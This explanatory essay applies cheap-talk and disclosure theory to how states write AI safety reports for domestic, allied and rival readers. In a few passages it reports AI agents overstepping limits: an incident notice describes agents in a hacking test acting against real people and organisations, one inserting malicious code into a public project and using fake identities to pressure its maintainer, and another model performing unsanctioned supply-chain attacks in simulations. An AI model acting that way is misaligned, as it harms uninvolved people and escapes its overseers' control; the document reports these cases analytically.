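# How domestic, allied and rival audiences shape a state's AI safety reports

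## What states publish about AI safety, and who reads it

Several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, South Korea and China, now test advanced AI models in some form, or support bodies that do, and publish part of what they find. Their publications go by many names, but *safety report* can cover any official or state-backed publication on how AI models behave and fail, and on how people control them. This includes test results, surveys of trends, incident notices and statements of commitments.

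Most of these documents are public, so the state that issues one cannot choose its readers, who include voters at home, friendly governments, customers abroad and rivals. A *rival* is a state that distrusts the reporting state and may respond to what it learns by racing, taking countermeasures or bargaining harder. Economists and political scientists have theories about speakers who face several audiences at once, but they built them for firms and for leaders in diplomatic crises, so applying them to AI testing takes some care. These theories can help show how much a rival still learns from a report written with other readers in mind.

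### One finding, four readers

Suppose a state publishes the following invented sentence: our strongest model is highly capable, and its safeguards fail in one test in ten. (Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack.)

The domestic public will mostly notice the second half. One in ten sounds like a lot for a product that banks and schoolchildren use, and few people will ask what the tests were. Others may be reassured that a public body runs tests at all. This audience wants protection and some sign that its government is in charge. In the United States, for example, ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described growing public anxiety over out-of-control AI agents and reported that Congress began asking in August why the government's testing centre had stopped publishing its reports.

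An allied government that is deciding whether to run the model in its hospitals or its defence ministry reads the report more carefully. It wants to know how the safeguards fail, under what kind of attack, and whether the test resembled its own planned use. It also has to judge whether the reporting state would admit a worse result, and an admitted flaw may help persuade it. With this audience, the reporting state aims at *reassurance*, which means convincing another state that it can rely on the reporting state or need not fear it.

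A failure rate of one in ten means little to a foreign buyer, such as a ministry or a phone company, until it has seen the price and the competing model's failure rate. If the competitor fails three times in ten, publishing the figure helps sell the model. If the competitor has published nothing, the seller that disclosed its failures may look worse. States care about this because published results affect their *industrial prestige*, the standing of their AI industry with buyers, investors and other governments. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing spent a whole week in July 2026 arguing over whose models other countries should use.

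The rival has the least reason to take the sentence at face value. "Highly capable" is a reason to speed up its own programme. "Safeguards fail" could point to a weakness it can exploit or to an accident that will cross borders. The rival may also suspect the other side of exaggerating the danger so that everyone else slows down. China reacted with something close to this suspicion in September 2026, although the message came from a company and not a state. Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, had published an essay calling for a slowdown of AI development on safety grounds. ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and the state-run *Global Times* called the remarks a Cold War playbook. Beijing had some grounds for seeing the essay as hostile, since Amodei also argued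 for keeping US restrictions on chip sales to China. He called for cooperation with China too, but this did little to improve the essay's reception there.

When a state publishes a safety report, all its readers get the same text. If it could report to each separately, it would probably tell the public about its controls, give an ally the full test log and give a buyer a flattering comparison. What it told a rival would depend on whether it hoped to deter or calm them. These roles can also overlap. Britain, for example, is an ally of the United States, a customer of its AI companies and a publisher of tests on their models.

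### Kinds of safety report

On 29 December 2025, South Korea's science ministry published the country's first safety evaluation of an AI model. The evaluation covered a domestic model, Kanana Essence 1.5 from Kakao. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), the ministry reported that the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks. Both rival models dated from 2024, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison seems aimed at potential buyers.

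Published tests of foreign models look much like tests of domestic ones, but the politics differ. In July 2026 the American and British testing bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that it performed well below the leading US models on cyberattack tasks.

A trends report pools many tests over a longer period. Britain's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. The UK government's press announcement for it, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, closely resembles the invented sentence above. It reports that safeguards are improving and companies are making "huge strides", but also that every system tested remains open to some form of bypass, so readers can take away either the progress or the remaining weakness.

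In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident notice about a test of AI agents' hacking skills. *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that the agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

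A statement of commitments may contain no findings. In September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact after a meeting with AI executives, including the heads of Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, 2026). ABC News reported that as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

Money Today (2026) quoted South Korea's science ministry in August as calling government evaluations of commercial models very few and exceptional. The ministry credited Britain with two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia with none. The British figure is too low. The publications list of Britain's AISI shows three joint assessments with the Americans by that date, as well as evaluations the institute ran without them, including those of Anthropic's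 Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The article described South Korea as the leader in publishing such results, so a count of safety reports can also involve some industrial prestige.

### The bodies that publish

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its earlier publications carry the old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing, and says it evaluates American and adversary systems for national security risks. The centre is also meant to guard American technology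 against burdensome foreign regulation and help secure US dominance of international standards. A distrustful reader will notice that the same office tests AI systems and promotes American trade interests.

CAISI's public output has become irregular. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while it and other agencies carried out a new executive order. By November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the centre released its Kimi K3 assessment in July, after the instruction to pause, and on 24 November it asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability people gain from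 using AI.

Britain's AISI, which sits in the Cabinet Office, has a shorter brief. The government page *AI Security Institute* gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Because "governments" is plural, foreign officials seem to be among the intended readers from the start. AISI also has about eight times the US centre's budget of $10 million a year, by ABC News' figures.

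The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, does much of the comparable testing in China. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identifies it as a promising counterpart for foreign institutes on evaluations. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, Chinese companies register their models for the 2026 round, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results.

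The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese universities, research institutions and think tanks, including CAICT. It has a different role, which Tsinghua University describes as representing China in exchanges with AI safety institutions abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out that the Mandarin term for "safety" also means "security", as in "national security". This ambiguity is one difficulty for foreign readers of any Chinese safety report.

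### Reporting on other people's models

Companies build the models that CAISI and AISI test, and a state can look inside most of the strongest American models only if the company agrees. NIST describes the leading companies as partners that work voluntarily with CAISI before they release a model. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and these continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a state may find it easier to test a rival's open model than a closed one from its own industry.

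This gives the company some influence over the report, or at least gives the state a reason to consider how the company will react, because a body that embarrasses a developer could lose its access. AISI's record suggests that the effect is not overwhelming. Its incident notice attributed 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 by name, and in September 2026 AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Both firms are American, though, and it is less clear whether a state body would be as blunt about its own national champion. In a voluntary scheme like CAICT's, a firm that expects a poor result can choose not to register.

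Company ownership also makes missing results harder to interpret, because an outsider often cannot tell whether the state withheld a result, the company refused the test, or nobody ran one.

### What could make a reader believe it

Game theorists sort messages by what, if anything, stops the sender from lying.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the sender and that readers cannot check, such as "Our safeguards are strong." It can still inform readers when they want the same outcome as the sender. An ally that would suffer from the same accident has good reason to heed a warning, while a rival has less because the sender might gain by misleading it.

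*Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot fake. Kimi K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench, reported in the assessment of the model, nearly meets this definition. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, with 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Moonshot had scheduled an open release of the model, so a laboratory in Beijing could run the same test and expose an invented figure, though it would need the same settings to get the same score. The US averages are much harder to check, because CAISI did not name all the models included in them and tested the models with safeguards off, which ordinary users cannot do.

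A *costly signal* is an act or promise that readers believe because a different kind of state would find it too burdensome. In a made-up example, a reputation for careful testing is worth 10 to any state. The burden of letting in outside inspectors is 2 for a careful state, in time and bother, and 15 for a careless one, because of what the inspectors would find. The careful state gains 8 overall, so it admits them. The careless state would lose 5, so it refuses, and a reader can tell the two apart. If the burden were 5 for both, both would admit inspectors and the reader could not distinguish them. A signal therefore has to burden the two kinds of state differently, because readers can't learn which kind a state is from a burden, however large, that is equal for both and that both would accept.

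Real safety reports tend to mix these. In the invented sentence, "highly capable" is cheap talk, while "one in ten" becomes verifiable only if the state releases the tests along with access to the model. AISI's incident notice reports that 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, 19 in all. Outsiders hold some of the evidence, since the attempted code change took place on GitHub, a public platform, where a human maintainer rejected it. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. But the total of 19 rests on AISI's own review of its logs, so the figures are only partly checkable. AISI's statement that its investigation found no resulting real-world harm is cheap talk in the technical sense. It may well be true, but a foreign reader has no way to check it.

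AISI also promised to monitor its tests in real time and tighten control over internet access, and said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. A promise of better monitoring is easy to make, but AISI did publish an update on its security changes on 1 October, which readers can compare with the promise. The planned outside review is a more credible signal, because an institute hiding something worse would fear it. However, AISI and METR were still working out the scope when the notice appeared, and a narrow enough review would give such an institute little to fear.

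### Unraveling

Under the right conditions, a sender with verifiable evidence cannot hide a mediocre result by keeping quiet. Economists worked this out around 1980 for sellers and product quality, and the argument applies equally well to states.

In a simple example, five states have each tested a model, and their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best. Readers know the five scores but not which state has which. Each state can publish proof of its score or publish nothing, and readers assume that a silent state has the average score of all the silent states.

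| States still silent | What readers assume about a silent state | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Suppose five states have safety scores from 1 to 5, and readers assume that any state that hasn't published its score has the average score of those that haven't. At first readers assume every state has a 3, so the states with a 4 and a 5 publish. The state with a 3 had no reason to publish while readers assumed the correct score, but now they assume it has a 2, so it publishes too. That lowers the assumed score for the remaining two states to 1.5, so the state with a 2 publishes. The state with a 1 can publish or not, since readers now know its score either way.

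This process is called *unraveling*. Readers come to treat silence as bad news until every sender but the worst discloses. It does not depend on the number five, because in any silent group with unequal scores the average is below the best score, so the best member always gains by disclosing. The steps also don't have to happen over time, since states and readers who can follow the reasoning will go straight to the outcome in the last row.

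The argument does need several assumptions:

- Readers know that each state has a result it could publish.
- Publishing is free, and gives away nothing except the score.
- Nobody can forge the proof, and everyone understands the scale.
- Readers are suspicious enough to follow the chain of reasoning, and states expect them to be.
- There is a single audience, it always prefers higher scores, and every state wants to look as good to it as possible.

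The last of these fits a seller facing a buyer but fits a safety report poorly, most obviously when the score measures skill at cyberattack. A buyer of security tools may reward a 5, while a rival may respond to it with countermeasures. A state with a 5 can therefore have good reason to keep quiet, and a rival that takes its silence for a 1 will badly underestimate the state's capability.

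## Claims that readers cannot check: one public statement, two audiences

A government that can't or won't show its test results can still publish a sentence such as "our models are under control". A rival would ignore this claim in a private letter, since a government whose models were out of control could say the same. But a public statement also reaches the government's own citizens, who will act on it. If misleading them would hurt the government enough, it may tell everyone the truth, and the rival can then learn something from the statement.

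Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when this happens. The AI examples and numbers used here to illustrate their model are invented.

### The model

Suppose a government knows whether its strongest models are well controlled or have serious control failures. Its own public and a rival don't know, and they start with the same estimate of how likely each is. After the government publishes a statement, each reader picks one of two actions. The public can carry on using the models, which is better for it if they are well controlled, or demand restrictions, which is better if they aren't. The rival has a similar choice, say between leaving the models alone and probing them for weaknesses. Both readers want the truth, because each does best when its action fits the facts.

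The government doesn't always want them to have it. Its interests come down to four numbers:

- v₁ is what the government gets if the models are well controlled and the public acts accordingly.
- v₂ is what it gets if there are serious failures and the public acts accordingly.
- w₁ and w₂ are the corresponding amounts for the rival's actions.

The government gets zero from a reader that acts on a mistake, so a negative number means that it would rather have that reader mistaken. Its total is the sum of what it gets from the two readers. The statement itself is cheap talk, and lying carries no penalty. (Penalties for broken promises need a different theory, that of audience costs.)

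Readers should believe a statement only if the government would still tell the truth when believed. When the public is the only audience and the models are well controlled, the government gains v₁ by telling the truth and zero by lying, so it is honest as long as v₁ is not negative. If there are serious failures, it is honest as long as v₂ is not negative. Both conditions must hold, because a government that would lie about failures says "well controlled" whatever the facts, and a public that understands this learns nothing from the statement. When the rival is the only audience, w₁ and w₂ must not be negative.

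When both readers see the same statement, a lie misleads both of them and brings zero in total. The truth brings v₁ + w₁ if the models are well controlled and v₂ + w₂ if they aren't. An honest public statement is therefore believable when

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

These conditions are easier to meet than the private ones. If all four numbers are non-negative, both sums are too, so a government that would be honest with each reader separately will also be honest with both together. The reverse doesn't hold, because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one. Farrell and Gibbons sort the possibilities into five cases, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

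| Case | (v₁, v₂) | (w₁, w₂) | Sums | Would the public alone believe it? | Would the rival alone believe it? | Is it believable in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (7, 4) | yes | yes | yes |
| One-sided discipline | (5, 3) | (2, −2) | (7, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| Subversion | (5, 3) | (2, −4) | (7, −1) | yes | no | no |
| Mutual discipline | (4, −1) | (−2, 3) | (2, 2) | no | no | yes |
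| No communication | (4, −1) | (2, −2) | (6, −3) | no | no | no |

*Discipline* occurs when the presence of a second audience makes a public statement credible to a reader who would not have believed it in private. It is one-sided if the other reader would have believed the statement in private, and mutual if neither would have. *Subversion* occurs when the presence of a second audience destroys the credibility that a statement would have had in private.

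No government can address millions of its own citizens without foreign embassies hearing about it, so a private statement to the public is only a benchmark. Comparing the public statement with it still shows what the public could have believed if the rival had not been reading.

### Three sets of stakes

In a hypothetical example of one-sided discipline, hospitals and banks already depend on the country's models. If the models are well controlled, the government gains 5 when the public keeps using them. If they have serious failures, it still gains 3 when people know and take precautions, because accidents among unprepared users would be worse for it. If the rival knows the models are well controlled, it doesn't bother to probe them, and the government gains 2. If the rival knows they have serious failures, it looks for the weak spots, and the government loses 2.

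In a private letter to the rival, this government would write "well controlled" whatever the facts, so the rival would learn nothing. In public, lying about serious failures would avoid a loss of 2 with the rival but cause a loss of 3 at home, so the government admits them. The rival can therefore believe a public admission, and it can also believe a public statement of "well controlled", because a government with serious failures would have admitted them.

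Suppose instead that the failures affect models that guard military networks, so the rival's knowledge of them hurts the government by 4 rather than 2. Admitting serious failures now brings 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the zero from a lie. The government therefore says "well controlled" in every case, and neither the public nor the rival can believe it. The public would have had good reason to believe the statement if the rival had not been reading, so the rival has subverted it. This also hurts the government, which can no longer convince its own citizens when its models really are well controlled.

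With these stakes at home, the switch comes when w₂ falls below −3, so one-sided discipline is a middle ground between full communication and subversion, as Farrell and Gibbons point out. A rival reading a reassuring statement has to judge whether the government would lose more at home by lying than it would lose abroad by telling the truth. Knowing that the government would like to fool it isn't enough, because that is true under both one-sided discipline and subversion.

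Much the same thing happens to a company whose announcements reach both investors and a competitor thinking of entering its market. The company wants to be honest with investors and always wants to scare off the competitor. Whether anyone can believe its announcements depends on which audience it cares about more. Farrell and Gibbons also apply the idea to summit meetings, suggesting that heads of state who had to negotiate entirely in public might do nothing but posture for their audiences.

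For the mutual discipline case, suppose instead that the rival chooses between speeding up its own AI programme and holding back. Speeding up suits the rival if the government's models are well controlled and ready for use. If those models have serious failures, the rival would hold back to guard against the same kind of failure. The government always wants the rival to hold back. It loses 2 if its models are well controlled and the rival finds out, and gains 3 if there are serious failures and the rival heeds the warning. So in private it would always tell the rival that the failures are serious. China's foreign ministry seemed to suspect this kind of exaggeration in Amodei's essay.

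At home, the same government faces an election and always wants calm. It gains 4 if the public rightly trusts that the models are well controlled, and loses 1 if the public learns of serious failures. If it spoke only to its citizens, it would always say "well controlled". It wants the rival to believe the opposite, but a public statement reaches both audiences. If the models are well controlled, claiming serious failures would avoid a loss of 2 with the rival but give up the gain of 4 at home. If there are serious failures, hiding them would avoid the loss of 1 at home but give up a gain of 3 with the rival. The government does better by telling the truth in both cases, so each audience can believe a public statement that it would have ignored in private.

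The model assumes that both readers know the government's stakes, but a real rival usually has to guess them. Suppose readers think it equally likely that the rival's knowledge of serious failures would hurt the government by 2 or by 4. Suppose they also start out thinking that good control and serious failures are equally likely. Out of 100 such governments, 50 have well-controlled AI models and say so. Of the 50 with serious failures, 25 admit them and 25 claim good control. All 25 admissions are therefore true, but only 50 of the 75 reassurances are. The statements still carry information if readers are willing to act on odds of two to one, though the rival can fully believe an admission and has to discount a reassurance.

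### Why a government may prefer to say nothing

Honesty is possible under these conditions, but not guaranteed. If readers expect empty words, they will ignore whatever the government publishes, and the government then has no reason to choose its words with care. Such an equilibrium, in which readers learn nothing from the statement, always exists.

Farrell and Gibbons argue that the silent equilibrium will often break down. The government could unexpectedly make a claim and point out that it gains from being believed only if the claim is true. Economists call such a message a neologism. With only one reader, the government does at least as well in the honest equilibrium as in the silent one, because honest talk lets it bring about either of the reader's two actions, including the one the reader would have taken if the government had stayed silent.

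Silence may leave two readers acting on opposite assumptions, which no believable statement made to both could do. Farrell and Gibbons call such a situation "incoherent". In their example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. Each will leave the firm if she learns the other is getting the job, but will stay if she still has a fair chance, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing.

The government in the mutual discipline story can be in the same position. Suppose its citizens gain 3 from using models that are well controlled and 1 from restricting models that aren't. If they know nothing more, they keep using the models as long as they think the chance of good control is at least one in four. Suppose also that the rival gains 1 from speeding up when the government's models are well controlled and 3 from holding back when they aren't. The rival then holds back unless it thinks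 the chance of good control is at least three in four. If both audiences think the chance is between those two figures, the government can get the calm public and cautious rival it wants by saying nothing.

| | Honest public statement | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Models are well controlled | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Models have serious failures | −1 + 3 = 2 | 3 |

In both rows, the government does better by staying silent than by being honest, because in each case silence leaves one reader mistaken, as the government wants. It therefore has no reason to make the unexpected speech, even though both readers would believe it. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a sender to avoid speaking in public at all, though it might be willing to make empty statements in private.

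In this case, a government with well-controlled models and one with serious failures both prefer to keep quiet, so a rival cannot tell from silence which one it is facing. The rival would therefore be wrong to treat silence as bad news, which is what readers do in the unraveling argument.

The preference for silence depends on what readers already believe. If a run of good news raised their estimate of the chance of good control above three in four, the rival would speed up without waiting for a statement. A government with serious failures would then get a payoff of 0 from silence, because both readers would be mistaken, and 2 from admitting the truth. Silence would also be harder to justify under one-sided discipline, where a sender may prefer it on average before learning the facts, but can't be better off silent in both cases once it knows them.

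### More than two possible truths

Safety reports usually describe matters of degree, so the truth can take more than two values. A statement can then reveal part of the truth, which blurs the distinctions between the five cases, especially between discipline and subversion, as Farrell and Gibbons acknowledge. They also conclude that, with two possible truths, a government that both readers would believe in private is always believable in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a master's thesis at Central European University, found that this can fail with three possible truths if the private talk reveals only part of the truth.

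Suppose the models may be well controlled, have minor failures or have serious failures. In that order, let the government's payoffs be (2, 2, −4) from the public knowing the truth and (−4, 2, 2) from the rival knowing it. The government wants its citizens to know the truth unless the failures are serious. It wants the rival to know unless the models are well controlled, because a rival that knew they were would race.

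The government can credibly tell each audience something in private. It can report either "well controlled" or "not fully controlled" to its citizens, as long as they respond to the vaguer phrase by preparing for minor failures. It can report either "serious failures" or "nothing serious" to the rival, as long as the rival takes the vaguer phrase to mean minor failures.

In public the sums are (−2, 4, −2), so minor failures are the only truth that the government would willingly state. It might try saying "minor failures" when that is true and something vague otherwise. But readers would then infer from the vague statement that the truth is at one of the extremes. If both readers respond by preparing for the worst, a government with serious failures gets −2 and would rather claim that they are minor. Readers then cannot tell the cases apart, and they learn nothing. McLean calls this mutual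 subversion, and illustrates it with a fundraiser whose two sponsors share a general aim but hold opposing political views on how to pursue it.

The result is rather fragile. If the public responded to the vague statement by relaxing while the rival prepared for the worst, the government would get 2 at either extreme and could be honest about minor failures after all. The three-type model also treats a slightly wrong response as completely wrong. For example, it assumes that a public that prepares for minor failures when the failures are serious does the government no more good or harm than one that hasn't prepared at all, which seems unlikely in real accidents.

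Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, drop that assumption. In their model the truth is a number from 0 to 1, which could stand for how serious the control failures are, and each reader chooses how strongly to respond. The government wants each response to equal the true number, while each reader prefers a response that differs from it by a fixed amount, called the reader's bias. A public with a bias of +½ reacts more strongly than the government would like, by half the length of the scale, which tempts the government to play the failures down. A rival with a bias of −½ is less cautious than the government would like, which tempts the government to exaggerate them.

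The main examples assume that every score is equally likely and that the government's loss from each reader is the square of the gap between the response and the score. A public statement then works as though the government were addressing one reader whose bias is the average of the two. Biases of +½ and −½ average to zero, so the government can announce the exact score and both readers can believe it. Neither could have learned anything in private, so this is mutual discipline again. If the biases are 0 and ½, the average is ¼, which is too large for a public statement to convey any information. The unbiased reader could have learned the exact score in private, so this is subversion.

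Between those extremes, the government can report the score honestly only as a broad range. With biases of 0 and ¼, the most informative public statement tells readers only whether the score is above or below 0.75. A vague report may be as much as the government can say while remaining believable, so a rival should not assume that it hides a lie. If the government cares more about one reader, that reader's bias gets more weight in the average.

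Goltsman and Pavlov find no mutual subversion in their model, because the average of two small biases is also small. They note that it becomes possible when senders can make verifiable statements. Mutual subversion therefore seems to require fairly special circumstances when nobody can check the claims.

The sender can also combine a public statement with private ones. In an example with the same biases of 0 and ¼, the unbiased reader is an ally and the other is a rival that overreacts. The government publishes a grade, "low" if the score is below about 0.73 and "high" if it is above. It privately gives the ally the exact score only when the grade is "high". Its average loss is about 0.129, compared with 0.135 if it speaks only in public and 0.146 if it speaks only in private.

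Although the two governments want the same thing, withholding the exact score from the ally after a low grade makes the public grade believable. A government with a high score is tempted to publish "low" to calm the rival. If it did, the ally would respond to a vague low grade when the government needs a strong and precise response. If the ally always received the exact score, a false grade would not harm the ally's response, and the rival would have no reason to believe any grade. So a rival may be able to trust a public report more when it knows that the reporting state's allies have to rely on the same report.

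The weak point is that the government has to keep quiet with a friend it would like to inform, which Goltsman and Pavlov accept may seem unnatural. The gain over a purely public statement is also only about 4%. Finding out whether governments really use separate channels in this way would require historical and diplomatic records.

Adding a third audience is simpler, at least with two possible truths, because McLean shows that the government's numbers for all the audiences can be added together. In the subversion case, admitting serious failures brings the government 3 at home and −4 from the rival, for a sum of −1. Suppose there is also an ally with the numbers (1, 2), where the 2 reflects the government's wish that a partner using the same models hear of failures early. The sum for serious failures rises to 1, and the statement becomes believable again. Neither the public nor the ally could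 have made it believable alone, since 3 and 2 are each less than 4. In McLean's example, voters can't believe an incumbent politician on public spending until both foreign investors and the European Union are also listening.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Nobody can compare what a real government privately knows with what it publishes, at least not at the time. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, avoided this problem by running the two-audience game with 48 Princeton students. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who reported heads or tails and was free to lie. The receivers then chose their actions, after which everyone saw the true result and their own payoffs.

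The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, with six sets of payoffs. They then played 20 rounds in groups of three, in which the sender had to give both receivers the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the earlier pair games, so the researchers could see the effect of adding a second receiver. The games covered all five cases that Farrell and Gibbons described. Under one-sided discipline, for example, the sender gained 25 points if receiver 1 acted on the truth and 15 points if receiver 2 acted on a lie. The subversion game was the same except that the sender gained only 10 points if receiver 1 acted on the truth.

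| Case | Sender truthful to receiver 1 alone | Sender truthful to receiver 2 alone | Sender truthful in public | Receiver 1 acted on public message | Receiver 2 acted on public message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
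| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Theory predicts honesty rates of 100% wherever an honest equilibrium exists and 50% elsewhere, because a message unrelated to the coin still matches it half the time. Senders' honesty changed in the predicted direction in every comparison. The largest effect came from mutual discipline, where honesty rose from 43% and 63% in private to 94% in public. Subversion was weaker than predicted. Senders who gained by lying to both audiences still told the truth 80% of the time, which fits earlier experiments in which people lied less than their interests would suggest.

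The receivers did worse, and the most striking failure was by receiver 2, which is in the rival's position in the first AI example. Under one-sided discipline, receiver 2 knew that the sender wanted to mislead it, but could also see that the sender had more to gain from being honest with receiver 1. With receiver 1 also listening, senders told the truth 92% of the time, but receiver 2 acted on the message only 17% of the time.

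Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers looked only at their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver. That can't be the whole explanation, because receivers who faced the same conflict alone acted on the message 56% of the time. Adding a friendlier audience seems to have made receivers more suspicious. In the subversion game, receiver 1 similarly acted on the message 22% of the time, although it was usually true.

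Receivers did much better under mutual discipline, but this is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks. They had already acted on the message 81% and 85% of the time in the corresponding private games, where they had no good reason to, so they hardly needed to change their behaviour to respond correctly in the public game.

The students made fewer mistakes as the 20 three-person rounds went on, and improved fastest in the games they found hardest. This is encouraging for the theory but less so for applying it to safety reports, because the students learned the truth after every round. A government reading a foreign safety report may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was accurate. But it can employ analysts to work out what the reporting government stands to lose at home, which the students had little time to do between rounds.

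A second experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013), also found that speaking in public disciplined communication, but much less than the theory implies. Participants reasoned through fewer steps when communication was public, apparently because a second receiver made the game harder to think about.

All of these games except one later variant leave out how readers respond to each other. In the basic model, the rival cares about the truth and its own action but not about what the public does. Li and Peeters (2016) relaxed this assumption in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*. An established firm described the size of a market to two companies that might enter it, and each company's profit depended on whether the other entered too. The firm had a reason to understate demand, but its messages still carried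 true information, which the companies picked up. Even so, their entry decisions were no more efficient than they would have been without any messages.

AI safety reports probably involve this kind of interaction too. If a report of serious failures leads the public to demand restrictions, the state's AI programme may slow down, and a rival will care about the slowdown whatever it thinks of the failures themselves. The government's gain from being honest with the public then depends partly on what the rival does next, so v and w cannot be calculated separately and added together.

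## Results that readers can check, and why some stay unpublished

When readers can check a government's test results, the government can't lie about them, so it either publishes or keeps quiet. If its only audience rewards high scores, almost every government can be expected to publish, because readers take silence for a poor result. This reasoning is known as the unraveling argument. Adding a second audience, such as a rival that punishes high scores, does not by itself stop unraveling. Sometimes it only reverses the order in which governments publish.

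The examples below use invented numbers, and the score measures capability, such as a model's skill at finding software flaws. Everyone can check a published score and knows what the government stands to gain or lose.

### Two audiences that respond in proportion

Suppose that for every point readers believe a government has scored, it gains 3 at home and loses 1 to the rival's countermeasures. It gains a net 2 per point, so it wants everyone to think its score is high. Unraveling therefore starts with the highest-scoring governments, as it would without a rival.

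Now suppose each point gains the government 1 at home and loses it 3 to the rival. Each point then leaves it 2 worse off, so it wants to look weak. The government with the lowest score has the most to gain from proving it. Once it publishes, the average score of the governments still silent rises, so the next lowest publishes too. This continues until only the government with the highest score is silent, and the rival can tell from its silence that its score is the highest.

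In both cases the two responses add up to a straight line, so every government wants to push readers' beliefs in the same direction. A rival can therefore still interpret silence, as long as it knows which response is larger. If it gets this wrong, it will mistake the strongest state for the weakest. If the two responses cancel out exactly, governments don't care what anyone believes, and silence means nothing in particular.

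Unraveling from the bottom has a practical problem. A government can't fake a high score on a well-run test, but it can easily get a low one by giving the model too little time or poor tools. A rival would therefore have good reason to doubt a low score unless it could run the test itself. The rival can do this with an open-weight model, but if the model is closed, governments with low scores may have no convincing way to start the unraveling.

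### A fixed cost of publishing

Unraveling stops early if publishing is burdensome. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, credit this result to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). The burden may come from preparing and verifying the evidence, or from what other people do with it. For example, a drinks company that lists its ingredients may give a competitor its secret recipe. If a state publishes its test questions, developers may train their models on them, which ruins the test.

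Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the government's reward equals the score that readers believe it has, and publishing costs c. Governments below some threshold t keep quiet. Their average score is t/2, so this is what readers assume about any silent government. A government exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If a government loses 10 points by publishing, governments with scores below 20 stay silent, and readers credit each of them with a score of 10. A government with a score of 15 would be left with 5 if it published, so it prefers silence. If publishing would lose a government 50 points or more, no government publishes.

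For each extra point a government loses by publishing, the range of scores that go unpublished grows by two points, because each government that stops publishing raises the average of the silent group and makes silence less damaging for the others. Silence still suggests a low score, but a rival can no longer tell a 2 from an 18.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that every result can be published even when publishing has a cost, contrary to a common conclusion from this model. Suppose, for instance, that the cost is a tenth of the score instead of a fixed 10. A government at the threshold t would then keep 0.9t by publishing and get t/2 by staying silent. These are equal only when t is zero, so every government publishes. The weakest governments gain little from publishing, but their cost is also very small.

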